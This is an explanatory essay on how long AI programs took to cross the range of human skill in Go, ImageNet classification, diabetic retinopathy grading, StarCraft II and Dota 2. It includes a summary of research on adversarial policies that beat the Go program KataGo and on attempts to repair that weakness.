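Before the match with Lee, Brundage's *AlphaGo and AI Progress* reported that Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, had called AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui a "large, sudden jump in strength". DeepMind's ratings, which come from games played at five seconds a move, allow an estimate of its size. On their scale, Fan Hui has 2,908 points, and 230 points are worth about one amateur rank.

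| Program | Hardware | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo, based on methods older than Monte Carlo tree search | 1 processor | 431 |
| Pachi | 16 processors | 1,298 |
| Zen | 8 processors | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 processors | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015, one machine | 48 processors, 8 GPUs | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo, October 2015, many machines | 1,202 processors, 176 GPUs | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, March 2016 | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
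| AlphaGo Master, January 2017 | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, October 2017 | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

If GnuGo represents the level of 2006, the best programs gained about 1,500 points in the next nine years, or 166 a year. Running on one machine, AlphaGo was 961 points above Crazy Stone, which is nearly six years of progress at that rate. The version that played Fan Hui was 1,211 points above Crazy Stone, or about seven years.

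But progress had slowed before AlphaGo. Zen was 5 dan on KGS in 2011, and the best programs were one rank higher in 2015. At that pace, about 58 points a year, AlphaGo was 17 to 21 years ahead. This second estimate is rough because ranks are coarse, but it explains why people who followed computer Go expected a win over a professional to take at least another decade.

A large part of the lead came from hardware. When DeepMind tested AlphaGo with a single GPU, its rating fell to 2,181. That is only about 250 points above Crazy Stone, or a year and a half of progress at the long-run rate, although AlphaGo had two seconds a move in this test and Crazy Stone earned its rating with five. Going from one GPU to eight added about 700 points, and going to 176 added another 250. Even the single-GPU version had trained on 50 GPUs for about a month, which was more than small teams could afford. Brundage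 thought nobody could say whether AlphaGo broke the trend without first adjusting for the extra effort, data and hardware, and that hardly anyone was modelling such trends carefully.

Hardware does not explain AlphaGo's gains after it beat Fan Hui. It gained about 600 points in the five months between that match and the one against Lee Sedol, and about 1,100 more in the next ten months, while the number of TPUs it used to play fell from 48 to four. The paper on AlphaGo Zero attributes about 600 points to a better kind of network, developed for image recognition, and about 600 more to combining the policy and value networks. Ratings from games between closely related programs can exaggerate such gains. The wiki page *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff* quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AlphaGo contained very little innovation and "yet it broke trends on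 Go performance". His argument fits these later gains better than the win over Fan Hui, which DeepMind achieved partly by using far more hardware than its rivals had.

### Losing to amateurs

By 2022 the strongest freely available Go program was KataGo, which learned much as AlphaZero did and was far better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the attacker, only to beat KataGo. They kept KataGo fixed, had the attacker play it repeatedly, and trained the attacker on the attacker's own moves. During its search, the attacker could also query KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

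The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing, which ended the game too early under the scoring rules for computer Go. These wins were close to a technicality, and a simple rule against early passing stopped the attack completely.

With that rule in place, a new attacker found a more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones and then captured the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined about 4,000 positions a move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker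 took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

The attacker scored 97.3% against a program stronger than every human, which corresponds to an Elo lead of about 620 points. But the attacker was a poor Go player, and amateurs could beat it. Together, these results break the assumption behind Elo ratings that differences in strength add up.

People could learn the strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on KGS. He also won after giving it a nine-stone handicap. Wang and colleagues point out that a professional given nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine.

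Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other players have used the strategy against several more. DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders could not test the strategy on it. But Wang and colleagues note that another group trained an attacker against a copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy used enough search to probably match a top-200 professional or better.

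### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developers began starting a small share of its training games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the trap was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after further training the attacker won 47% of games against the repaired program, using a slightly different version of the trap.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo versions and two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training the defender against it, for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but new ones got through:

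| Repair | Positions the defender examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prepared positions, KataGo of December 2023 | 512 | 91% |
| Prepared positions, KataGo of May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

By one estimate, examining 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play. The attacker that won 91% of its games used a new strategy that leads KataGo to give away two stones for nothing. Training the attacker that won 81% took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender.

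Their other repair was to use a different type of network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, which might make it hard to detect that a long chain of stones closes into a ring. They trained a professional-level program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant points directly, but it was vulnerable to the same trap. Tseng, McLean and colleagues report in the peer-reviewed version (2025) that no defence withstood attackers that could adapt to it. The repairs do make attacks harder, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI.

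With the network ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself faces opponents with the same blind spot, so neither side learns to exploit it. Tesauro had seen a similar danger in games without dice. Go is varied enough for self-play to produce superhuman strength, but apparently not varied enough for it to expose every serious mistake.

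The comparison with people is slightly unfair to the programs. Nobody can hold a human champion's play fixed and practise against it for millions of games. A champion would also learn to avoid the ring trap after losing to it once or twice, whereas KataGo's network stayed the same from game to game. But even novices can learn to avoid the trap, and Pelrine needed only game records to exploit it.

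When the crossing ended therefore depends on what "reliably above the best human" means. If the program only has to beat the best players when they play normal, strong Go, the crossing still ended in 2017. If it also has to beat anyone who has studied its weaknesses, KataGo had not met that standard by May 2024, and the field time would be at least 37 years.

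## Recognising images and eye disease

The chess and Go programs of 2017 made their own training games and used the rules to determine who had won. There are no such rules for deciding whether a photograph shows a beagle or whether a patient's eye needs treatment, so people label a large number of examples and the program learns to give the same answers. This method is close to imitation learning, with a label in place of a move.

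### The ImageNet challenge

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs in about 22,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest using part of it, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. Every photograph had one official label, and the organisers kept the test photographs' labels secret (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*).

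A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its top-5 error is the share of photographs for which none of the five matched the official label. Allowing five guesses is fairer when a photograph contains several things, since a picture of a dog on a sofa may be labelled only "sofa".

From 2012 the winners were convolutional neural networks, which detect small patterns in an image and combine them into larger ones. The network gives each category a probability *p*, and training adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

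loss = −log p(official label)

If the official label is "beagle" and the network gives it a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11. The loss depends on the label, not the dog's actual breed. Suppose people label 70% of one kind of unclear picture "beagle" and 30% "basset". The average loss is lowest when the network gives these labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so it learns the labellers' habits, including any regular mistakes.

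### Two annotators and five acquaintances

Russakovsky and colleagues also tested people. An untrained person found the task extremely hard, mainly because nobody knows the 1,000 categories offhand. So the team used two annotators who practised first, using a web page that showed 13 example pictures for each category.

One annotator practised on 500 ImageNet images, then labelled 1,500 test images with an error of 5.1%. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, had an error of 6.8% on the same images. The other annotator practised on 100 images and labelled 258 with an error of 12.0%, compared with GoogLeNet's 5.8% on those images. The 5.1% usually cited as "human-level" performance on ImageNet is therefore one person's score. Karpathy, a member of the team, wrote on the page for the labelling tool that this score took "a lot of training". At the annotators' average pace of one image a minute,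 practising on 500 images would take a little over eight hours.

More practice would probably have helped. Of the better annotator's 76 errors, 28 came from confusing similar species or breeds, and 18 from not knowing that the right category existed. Without these errors, the annotator would have missed 30 images, or 2%. The two annotators also made different mistakes. Of the 204 images that both labelled, both were wrong on 2.4%, while GoogLeNet was wrong on 4.9%.

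For the lower end of the scale, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) used five people from the researchers' own circle. They had no training and no time limit, and their errors ranged from 11% to 26%, with a median of 19%. The error rates of the winning programs passed the human figures in this order (the 2015 rate comes from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026)):

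| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Human figure it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | XRCE | 25.8% | Weakest untrained person (26%) |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% | Median untrained person (19%) |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | Annotator with 100 practice images (12.0%) |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | Best untrained person (11%) |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% | Annotator with 500 practice images (5.1%) |

AI Impacts concludes that programs took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from the level of an untrained human to that of a trained one. Before that, they had been below the untrained level for at least 14 years, counting from LeNet, a convolutional network from 1998.

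Those three years cover a much narrower range of human skill than the chess count does. AI Impacts ended its chess count at Carlsen's record, but the ImageNet count ends at a person with about a day's practice. Nobody labels these pictures competitively or professionally, so, as AI Impacts acknowledges, nobody knows how well a talented and highly trained person would do. The range also starts unusually high, because the five untrained people were new to the categories but had been recognising objects all their lives, whereas a beginner at chess has only just learned the rules.

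*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) made the first published claim to have beaten the human figure, reporting an error of 4.94%. The lead was about two images in 1,500. The annotator's figure came from a sample of that size and could easily be a percentage point too high or too low, so the result was closer to a tie. Later that year, ResNet clearly beat this one annotator with an error of 3.57%. Microsoft's researchers cautioned that their February result did not show that machine vision was better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

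### Fresh photographs and better labels

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* and ResNet used the original test photographs and labels. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a new test set, ImageNetV2, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The programs scored lower on it but ranked in almost the same order. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) puts the drop at 11–14% when a program has only one guess. It attributes much of the drop to ImageNetV2 having more photographs with several valid labels, so the programs may have lost less ability than the scores suggest.

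If the new photographs were harder, people should do worse on them too. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, tested this with five trained people over a year. The labellers first went through 40,000 photographs from both sets and recorded every label that fitted, so that a correct answer would not count as wrong for differing from the official one. Then the five took the test themselves.

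Only the newest programs, from 2020, matched the best of the five people. Shankar and colleagues report that people did equally well on the old and new photographs, while every program did worse on the new ones. On the 590 object categories, people were still 4% ahead of the best program on the original photographs and about 10% ahead on the new ones. The programs must have made up the difference on the remaining categories, which are mostly animals. This agrees with the earlier error counts, in which GoogLeNet confused species and breeds much less often than the annotator did.

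By this standard, programs took about eight years after AlexNet to match a good trained person, instead of three. The two figures measure somewhat different things, because the 2015 result allowed five guesses and accepted only the official label.

The official labels turned out to be worse than their makers thought. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains that the original workers saw one proposed label per photograph and only had to confirm it. They could approve "sofa" without considering whether "beagle" was a better answer. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked the validation photographs and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong, a third of the photographs deserved more than one label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

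Russakovsky and colleagues had estimated that 0.3% of the labels were wrong. They based this on the mistakes of GoogLeNet and the better annotator, so they would have missed a wrong label that both had guessed. If 12% of the test labels are wrong too, ResNet's five guesses must have included the wrong official label for at least 8% of the photographs. Some of those labels were probably close to correct, such as a similar breed, and would have been reasonable guesses anyway.

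Others may be mistakes that the programs learned from the training labels. Volkov and colleagues found that programs trained on ImageNet gained at most 1.2% in accuracy when scored on the corrected labels. Language models that can also process images gained 5–6%, perhaps because they had picked up fewer of the ImageNet labellers' habits. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), in which five people checked each doubtful photograph, also found that recent programs had improved much less on its more careful labels than on the original ones.

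Bad labels can also make a program look worse than it is. In *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), reviewers checked the best programs' remaining errors and decided that nearly half were not errors, although another 40% were obviously wrong to a person. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) looked at photographs that most programs get wrong and found that about half of the errors involved wrong labels.

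The claim that machines passed humans in 2015 therefore holds for one contest and one annotator. People remained better at recognising ordinary objects in new photographs for at least five more years. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy an unseen challenge confounding todays AI* (2024), about research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, still described people as better in practical use. It attributed confusion on this point partly to test sets that do not control for image difficulty.

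### Diabetic retinopathy

Unlike labelling ImageNet, grading photographs of the retina is a skill with practical value in medicine. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye. This condition, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness. Screening programmes photograph the eyes of people with diabetes, and graders decide who has "referable" disease, meaning that they should see a specialist.

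Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the grader flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the grader clears. A grader or program that flags more patients usually raises its sensitivity but lowers its specificity, and flagging fewer usually does the opposite.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* (2018), by Aysja Johnson, collects results from two decades:

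| Year | Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Various | Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |
| 1996 | First known program | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| 2007 | Program | 86.2% | 76.8% |
| 2013 | Program | 96.8% | 59.4% |
| 2016 | Program by another team | 93.8% | 72.2% |
| 2016 | Google's program | 97.5% | 93.4% |

The first program scored better than the 2007 program on both measures, but the studies are probably not comparable, because they used different photographs and in some cases different definitions of disease. Johnson concludes that programs took about ten years to go from just below the experts to slightly above them, but her first and last dates are twenty years apart. The ten-year figure is right only if the count starts around 2007. She compares programs only with ophthalmologists, so her comparison doesn't cover the range from a human beginner upwards.

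Google's study, by Gulshan and colleagues, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016. They trained a network on 128,175 photographs. A panel of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network was a descendant of GoogLeNet and had a head start because it had already learned to classify pictures from the ImageNet contest.

For the main test, Gulshan and colleagues used 9,963 new photographs and took the majority opinion of at least seven ophthalmologists as the correct answer. They reported results at two settings, one of which gave the 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity in the table. The other flagged fewer patients and gave a sensitivity of 90.3% and a specificity of 98.1%, both higher than those of the average ophthalmologist in Johnson's collection.

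If 80 of 1,000 patients have referable disease, the more sensitive setting finds 78 of them and wrongly flags 61 healthy people. The average ophthalmologist finds 66 and wrongly flags 46. This comparison is rough because the ophthalmologists' average comes from several studies. Modern Retina's *Image-reading accuracy Increases with deep-learning DR algorithms* reports more modestly that the Google system was as accurate as ophthalmologists.

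The result also depends on which ophthalmologists the program is compared with. In a later study, summarised by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, ten ophthalmologists graded 1,796 photographs with and without an algorithm's help. According to Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy*, unaided general ophthalmologists were significantly less accurate than the algorithm. Retina specialists working alone were roughly level with the algorithm, with no significant advantage in accuracy, but with its help they began to do better than it did.

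### Screening in clinics

US regulators have authorised a program called IDx-DR to test for diabetic retinopathy on its own. A screening programme in San Francisco Bay Area clinics, which began in 2019, compared IDx-DR with human graders. *Artificial Intelligence Improves Patient Follow-Up in a Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Program*, a summary on the manufacturer's website, reports that IDx-DR returned results within 48 hours, compared with up to seven days for human graders. Faster results benefit patients, but they are not evidence that IDx-DR judges images better than people do.

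Independent tests in ordinary clinics have produced lower scores than Google's. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on 311,604 photographs of US veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders.

The largest such comparison comes from London. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited the makers of 25 systems to take part, and eight agreed. The researchers ran these systems on about 1.2 million photographs from some 200,000 screening visits in 2021 and 2022. None of the companies had trained their systems on these photographs or could see the human grades.

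| System | Share of referable cases flagged | Share of other cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% |
| *Standard for human graders* | *above 85%* | *below 20%* |

Only Remidio met both parts of the English screening service's standard for human graders. No system came near Google's 2016 figures, which correspond to 97.5% and 6.6%. However, Google did not take part, and a different set of patients can change the scores considerably.

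Rudnicka and colleagues considered a less demanding use, in which a system would clear low-risk patients and leave the rest to people. Such a system could raise many false alarms as long as it missed few serious cases. They estimate that this approach would cut human grading by 26–77%. They also conclude that all eight systems detected the more severe forms of the disease at least as well as first-line graders.

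That last conclusion depends on what counts as detection. First-line graders marked 95.4% of moderate-to-severe cases and 95.8% of the most advanced cases as referable, and every system flagged at least that many. But a system's flag meant only that it had found some retinopathy or could not assess the photograph. Graders noticed some retinopathy in 99.4% of the moderate-to-severe cases and 98.4% of the most advanced ones, and only two of the eight systems, NEC and EyeArt, beat both figures.

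### The limit set by labels

In the London programme, a second person checked every case where the first grader had found retinopathy, but only 10% of those where the first grader had found none. If the first grader misses the disease and nobody checks, the final grade is "healthy", and a system that correctly detects the disease is counted as giving a false alarm. Rudnicka and colleagues acknowledge that this favours the first-line graders and that the final human grade is "not an absolute ground truth". They cite an estimate that human graders miss 2–4% of referable cases.

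The same problem arises whenever human judgement is the answer key. If 5% of the key is wrong, a program that is always right scores 95%. A program can score higher only by repeating some of the key's mistakes, so above 95%, a higher score no longer shows that one program is better than another.

A program can still become better than the people who taught it. Suppose three graders are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

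0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972

A program that learned to predict the majority perfectly would be right 97.2% of the time, more often than any of the three. This may be how Google's network outperformed individual ophthalmologists after learning from their grades. The gain disappears if the graders all tend to make the same mistake, because the majority then makes it too. And if the program is scored against the majority's answers, we can't tell from its score whether it is better than the majority.

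To show that, researchers need a measure of the truth that does not come from the same judgements. Review of Optometry's *DR screening using AI comparable to retinal specialists* describes a study that used a separate research standard for grading retinopathy to score an AI system and doctors who examined patients directly. The AI system did about as well as retinal specialists. This is a fairer test, although that standard also relies on people to grade photographs.

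Patients' later outcomes are more independent evidence. The London team looked at 18,887 cases that graders had marked as referable in people whose eyesight was still good. Each system missed between 5 and 24 cases that led to an urgent hospital referral. These low numbers suggest that many of the apparent misses were mild or doubtful. But doctors made those referrals after a human grader had flagged the patient, so the figures don't cover disease that a system found and every grader overlooked. Measuring that would require following up the patients whom only the system had flagged.

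## StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II and Dota 2 are computer games that people play professionally. As in chess and Go, the rules determine who wins, and a computer can run thousands of games at once. In 2018 and 2019, DeepMind's StarCraft II program and OpenAI's Dota 2 program beat professional players. Both programs had advantages no human player has, and OpenAI's played a simplified version of Dota 2.

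### Harder than a board game

In StarCraft II, two players usually face each other. Each starts with a small base and a few workers, gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy every enemy building. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, a character with its own abilities, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other base.

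Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings, so they have to scout or guess what the enemy is doing. This makes it difficult to search ahead as AlphaZero does, because a program cannot work out the consequences of a position it doesn't know. DeepMind's AlphaStar and OpenAI Five both chose their actions directly from a neural network, without searching ahead.

The games also run in real time and offer far more choices than a board game. The figures below come from *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) and *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019).

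| Game | Decisions in a game | Choices at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 80 | 35 |
| Go | 150 | 250 |
| Dota 2 | about 20,000 | 8,000 to 80,000 |
| StarCraft II | thousands | about 10²⁶ |

The number for StarCraft is so large partly because a player can give a command to any combination of units.

StarCraft strategies also beat each other in circles, as in rock-paper-scissors. A program that practises only against its latest version may learn to beat it, forget how to beat older versions, and cycle through the same strategies without improving. Trial and error is unlikely to find some good strategies. A program that fights well on the ground will lose more games when it first builds aircraft, because it hasn't yet learned to use them, so it learns to stop building them.

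### Two decades of StarCraft programs

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020, AI Impacts) estimates that programs took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level, from the release of the original StarCraft in 1998 to December 2018, when AlphaStar beat a professional at StarCraft II.

Both endpoints are uncertain. The starting date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs, who thought that a program could have beaten a new player from the beginning. The professional used for the endpoint seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship standings. Korzekwa labels the interval "beginner to superhuman" in his table but claims only a high professional level in his text, so the figure does not cover the full range of human skill.

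Programs spent most of those years far below the experts. According to Vinyals and colleagues, no earlier StarCraft program had beaten even a strong casual player. As in Go, programs played at an amateur level for a long time and then improved quickly.

### How AlphaStar learned

AlphaStar began with imitation learning. DeepMind trained a network for each of the game's three "races", which have different units and need different strategies. The 2019 version learned as follows:

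1. The network learned to predict players' actions from 971,000 recorded games, all by players in the top 22%. It then trained further on 16,000 games won by much stronger players, with ratings above 6,200. (StarCraft's rating system works much like Elo.)
2. DeepMind made twelve copies and entered them in a league. Three "main agents", one for each race, tried to beat everyone. Three "main exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the main agents, and six "league exploiters" looked for weaknesses in the league as a whole.
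3. The copies played each other and improved by reinforcement learning.
4. At intervals, the system saved a frozen copy of each player as a permanent opponent. The league eventually contained almost 900 of these.
5. Throughout, the system penalised players for departing from the imitation network, and sometimes rewarded them for following an opening from a human game.

A main agent played about half its games against frozen opponents, and met the difficult ones most often. If it beats an opponent in a share *w* of games, the chance of choosing that opponent is proportional to

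(1 − w)^p

where *p* is a positive number that controls how strongly the choice favours difficult opponents. Suppose *p* is 1 and there are three opponents, which the agent beats 90%, 50% and 20% of the time. The formula gives them weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, so it picks them in about 7%, 36% and 57% of cases. An opponent that always loses drops out.

Trained only by imitation, AlphaStar had an average rating of 3,699, above 84% of human players but about 2,500 points below the players whose games it was trained on last. AlphaGo's policy network was also weaker than the people it imitated.

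Still, AlphaStar needed the human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero had become the best Go player in the world without any. DeepMind ran smaller experiments on one map, using a rating scale on which a program that never acts scores 0 and the game's easiest built-in opponent scores 418. Without human data, AlphaStar reached only 149. It reached 1,020 when it started from the imitation network, and 1,540 with the penalties and rewards for staying close to human play. A longer run without human data might have done better.

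The exploiters also raised the main agents' ratings from 1,540 to 1,824. Plain self-play produced strong players that forgot what they had learned. They won an average of 46% of games against their toughest earlier version, compared with 71% when they also practised against difficult older opponents.

### Ten wins and a loss

An earlier version of AlphaStar, which could play only the Protoss race on a single map, faced two professionals in December 2018. Its training league had run for 14 days, long enough for a single agent to accumulate up to 200 years of play. AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally plays a different race, 5–0. A week later, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a Protoss specialist, by the same score.

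If MaNa and AlphaStar had been equally strong, AlphaStar would have won all five games only about 3% of the time. But MaNa faced a different agent in each game, so he could not learn one agent's habits and exploit them in the next. In January 2019 he played a live game against another new version and won by repeatedly exploiting its clumsy response to his attacks.

### Speed and sight

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute. DeepMind's January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, gave the system's average as 277, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was high because he used keys that repeat a command rapidly, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's.

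Bursts of actions matter because a few seconds of fighting can decide a game. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined AlphaStar's games with MaNa and 15 games between professionals. In one game, MaNa peaked at 615 actions a minute early on, when he was switching between groups of units without giving them orders. AlphaStar peaked at 495, but it did so in battle, and every action was precise.

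Professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case of one exceeding about 450. In each of its wins over MaNa, AlphaStar had a five-second burst at a rate of almost 500 actions a minute or more. Korzekwa concluded that AlphaStar had probably won through speed, but he isn't an expert player and had to judge for himself which actions were part of a fight.

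AlphaStar could also see all visible units on the map at once. A person sees one part of the map in detail and has to move the game's camera to look elsewhere, which takes time and attention. In response, DeepMind built a version that had to use a camera, and it did almost as well in DeepMind's internal ratings. But those ratings came from games against other AlphaStar agents, so they didn't measure how much either advantage helped against people.

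Only the camera version lost to MaNa, but that doesn't settle the matter either. It had trained for just seven days, and Korzekwa noted that agents with that much training had lost 94% of their games to the agents that beat MaNa. He thought the camera and the short training were the most likely causes of the loss, but he could not rule out that the earlier agents had the same weakness and that MaNa had needed a few games to find it.

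Hardly anyone objected to Deep Blue's speed, because chess players take turns however fast they think. In StarCraft, a faster player can make more moves. That advantage is fair if the question is only whether a program can win, but a researcher who wants to know whether it makes better decisions has to hold speed roughly equal. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted definition of fairness for such matches.

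### The rules of 2019

DeepMind agreed on stricter conditions with professional players and Blizzard, the game's publisher:

| | December 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| View | All visible units at once | Camera, plus an overview map |
| Speed | 277 actions a minute on average, with faster bursts in combat | At most 22 actions in any 5 seconds |
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three |
| Maps | 1 | 4 |
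| Opponents | Two professionals | Anonymous games on the public server |

The new speed limit is looser than it looks because, according to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's October announcement, one of AlphaStar's actions can count as three on the game's own counter. The limit therefore allows bursts of up to 792 actions a minute. When AlphaStar played Protoss, its fastest burst was 587 effective actions a minute, while the fastest by a human opponent was 1,814. Some human peaks come from holding down a key, so it helps to compare average speeds too. AlphaStar's average was slightly higher, at 187 against 165.

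AlphaStar still received a list of units instead of a picture, and never had to aim a mouse. The new conditions felt fair to TLO, but he had joined the project and co-authored the paper. Better evidence comes from DeepMind's smaller experiments, in which halving the speed limit lowered AlphaStar's rating by only 4 points and removing it made AlphaStar weaker. DeepMind's researchers suggest that an agent without a limit may spend its training perfecting small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies. The opponents in those tests were programs, though, which may cope with fast attacks better than people do.

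After 27 days in the league, AlphaStar was in the top 0.5% of players. After 44 days, with 32 of Google's TPU chips training each agent, it was above 99.8% of them and had reached Grandmaster, the highest division:

| Race | Rating | Games won | Players rated higher, out of about 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | about 60 |
| Terran | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | about 130 |
| Zerg | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | about 220 |

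TLO's average rating on the same server was 6,336. By the rating formula Vinyals and colleagues used, he should win about 54% of games against the Protoss agent and 81% against the Zerg one. AlphaStar had beaten him 5–0 under the old conditions. The stricter interface probably explains part of the difference, but the new version also had to handle more races and maps, and TLO had played those five games with a race other than his usual one.

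### OpenAI Five

OpenAI trained its Dota program in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019, which included about 180 days of actual training. Five copies of one network each controlled a hero. They learned without data from human games, playing 80% of the time against the latest version of themselves and 20% against older ones.

Berner and colleagues don't give the amount of self-play in years, but it can be estimated from their other figures. By early April the run had completed about 220,000 rounds of training, each with 32 updates. Each update used one to three million time steps, and a time step covers 0.133 seconds of play. If the program used each step about once, as its designers intended, it had played the equivalent of 30,000 to 90,000 years by then.

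Human knowledge entered through the rewards. A program that counts future rewards for less than immediate ones has a time horizon

H = T / (1 − γ)

where *T* is the length of a step and γ is the factor by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes, and a win 45 minutes away counts for less than a millionth of its value. OpenAI therefore also gave rewards for collecting gold, destroying towers and other things that players agree are good. A small experiment that rewarded only winning still produced a program that could beat a simple scripted one, but learning took much longer. Later in training, OpenAI improved the program's play by extending the horizon to between six and twelve minutes.

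OpenAI Five played a simpler version of Dota 2 than people do. It and its opponents could use only 17 of the 117 heroes. If no hero appears twice, 17 heroes allow about 4.9 million pairings of teams, and 117 allow several billion times as many. OpenAI also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Simple hand-written rules controlled the program's equipment purchases, its choice of which abilities to improve, and its courier.

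OpenAI Five raised similar fairness questions. It received everything visible to its team at every step, while a person has to click around the map to see the same information. Its reaction time averaged 217 milliseconds. People typically take about 250 milliseconds to react to something they see, though Berner and colleagues had no reliable figures for Dota professionals.

### From defeats to the world champions

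The early results against strong teams were mixed:

| Date | Opponent | Won–lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2018 | Team of commentators | 2–1 |
| 9 August 2018 | Team Secret | 1–2 |
| 22–23 August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese veterans | 0–2 |
| 5 October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3–0 |
| 16 January 2019 | SG Esports | 4–0 |
| 1 February 2019 | Alliance | 3–0 |
| 13 April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2–0 |

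Two games against OG are even weaker evidence than Deep Blue's six against Kasparov. The twelve straight wins from October onwards are stronger evidence. If OpenAI Five's chance of winning each game had been below 78%, the probability of twelve straight wins would have been about 5% or less.

OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, to find out whether people could exploit its weaknesses. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. Excluding the 3,140 games that the human side abandoned, some of them before play had really begun, it still won 99.0%. Of the 3,193 teams that took part, 29 beat it, winning 42 games between them, so at least one team beat it more than once. After KataGo, that is a reason for caution, because if a few teams can find a weakness in four days, many more players might learn to exploit it within months.

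### How far they got

By the end of 2019, AlphaStar had not surpassed the best human players. It went from the top 16% of players to the top 0.2% in 44 days, but dozens of people still had higher ratings. Korzekwa watched games from that summer in which a player he took to be AlphaStar trapped its units behind its own buildings and kept to plans that were failing. MaNa said in October that he could still spot weaknesses. Because the games were anonymous, DeepMind never tested whether people would learn to beat the final version by playing it repeatedly.

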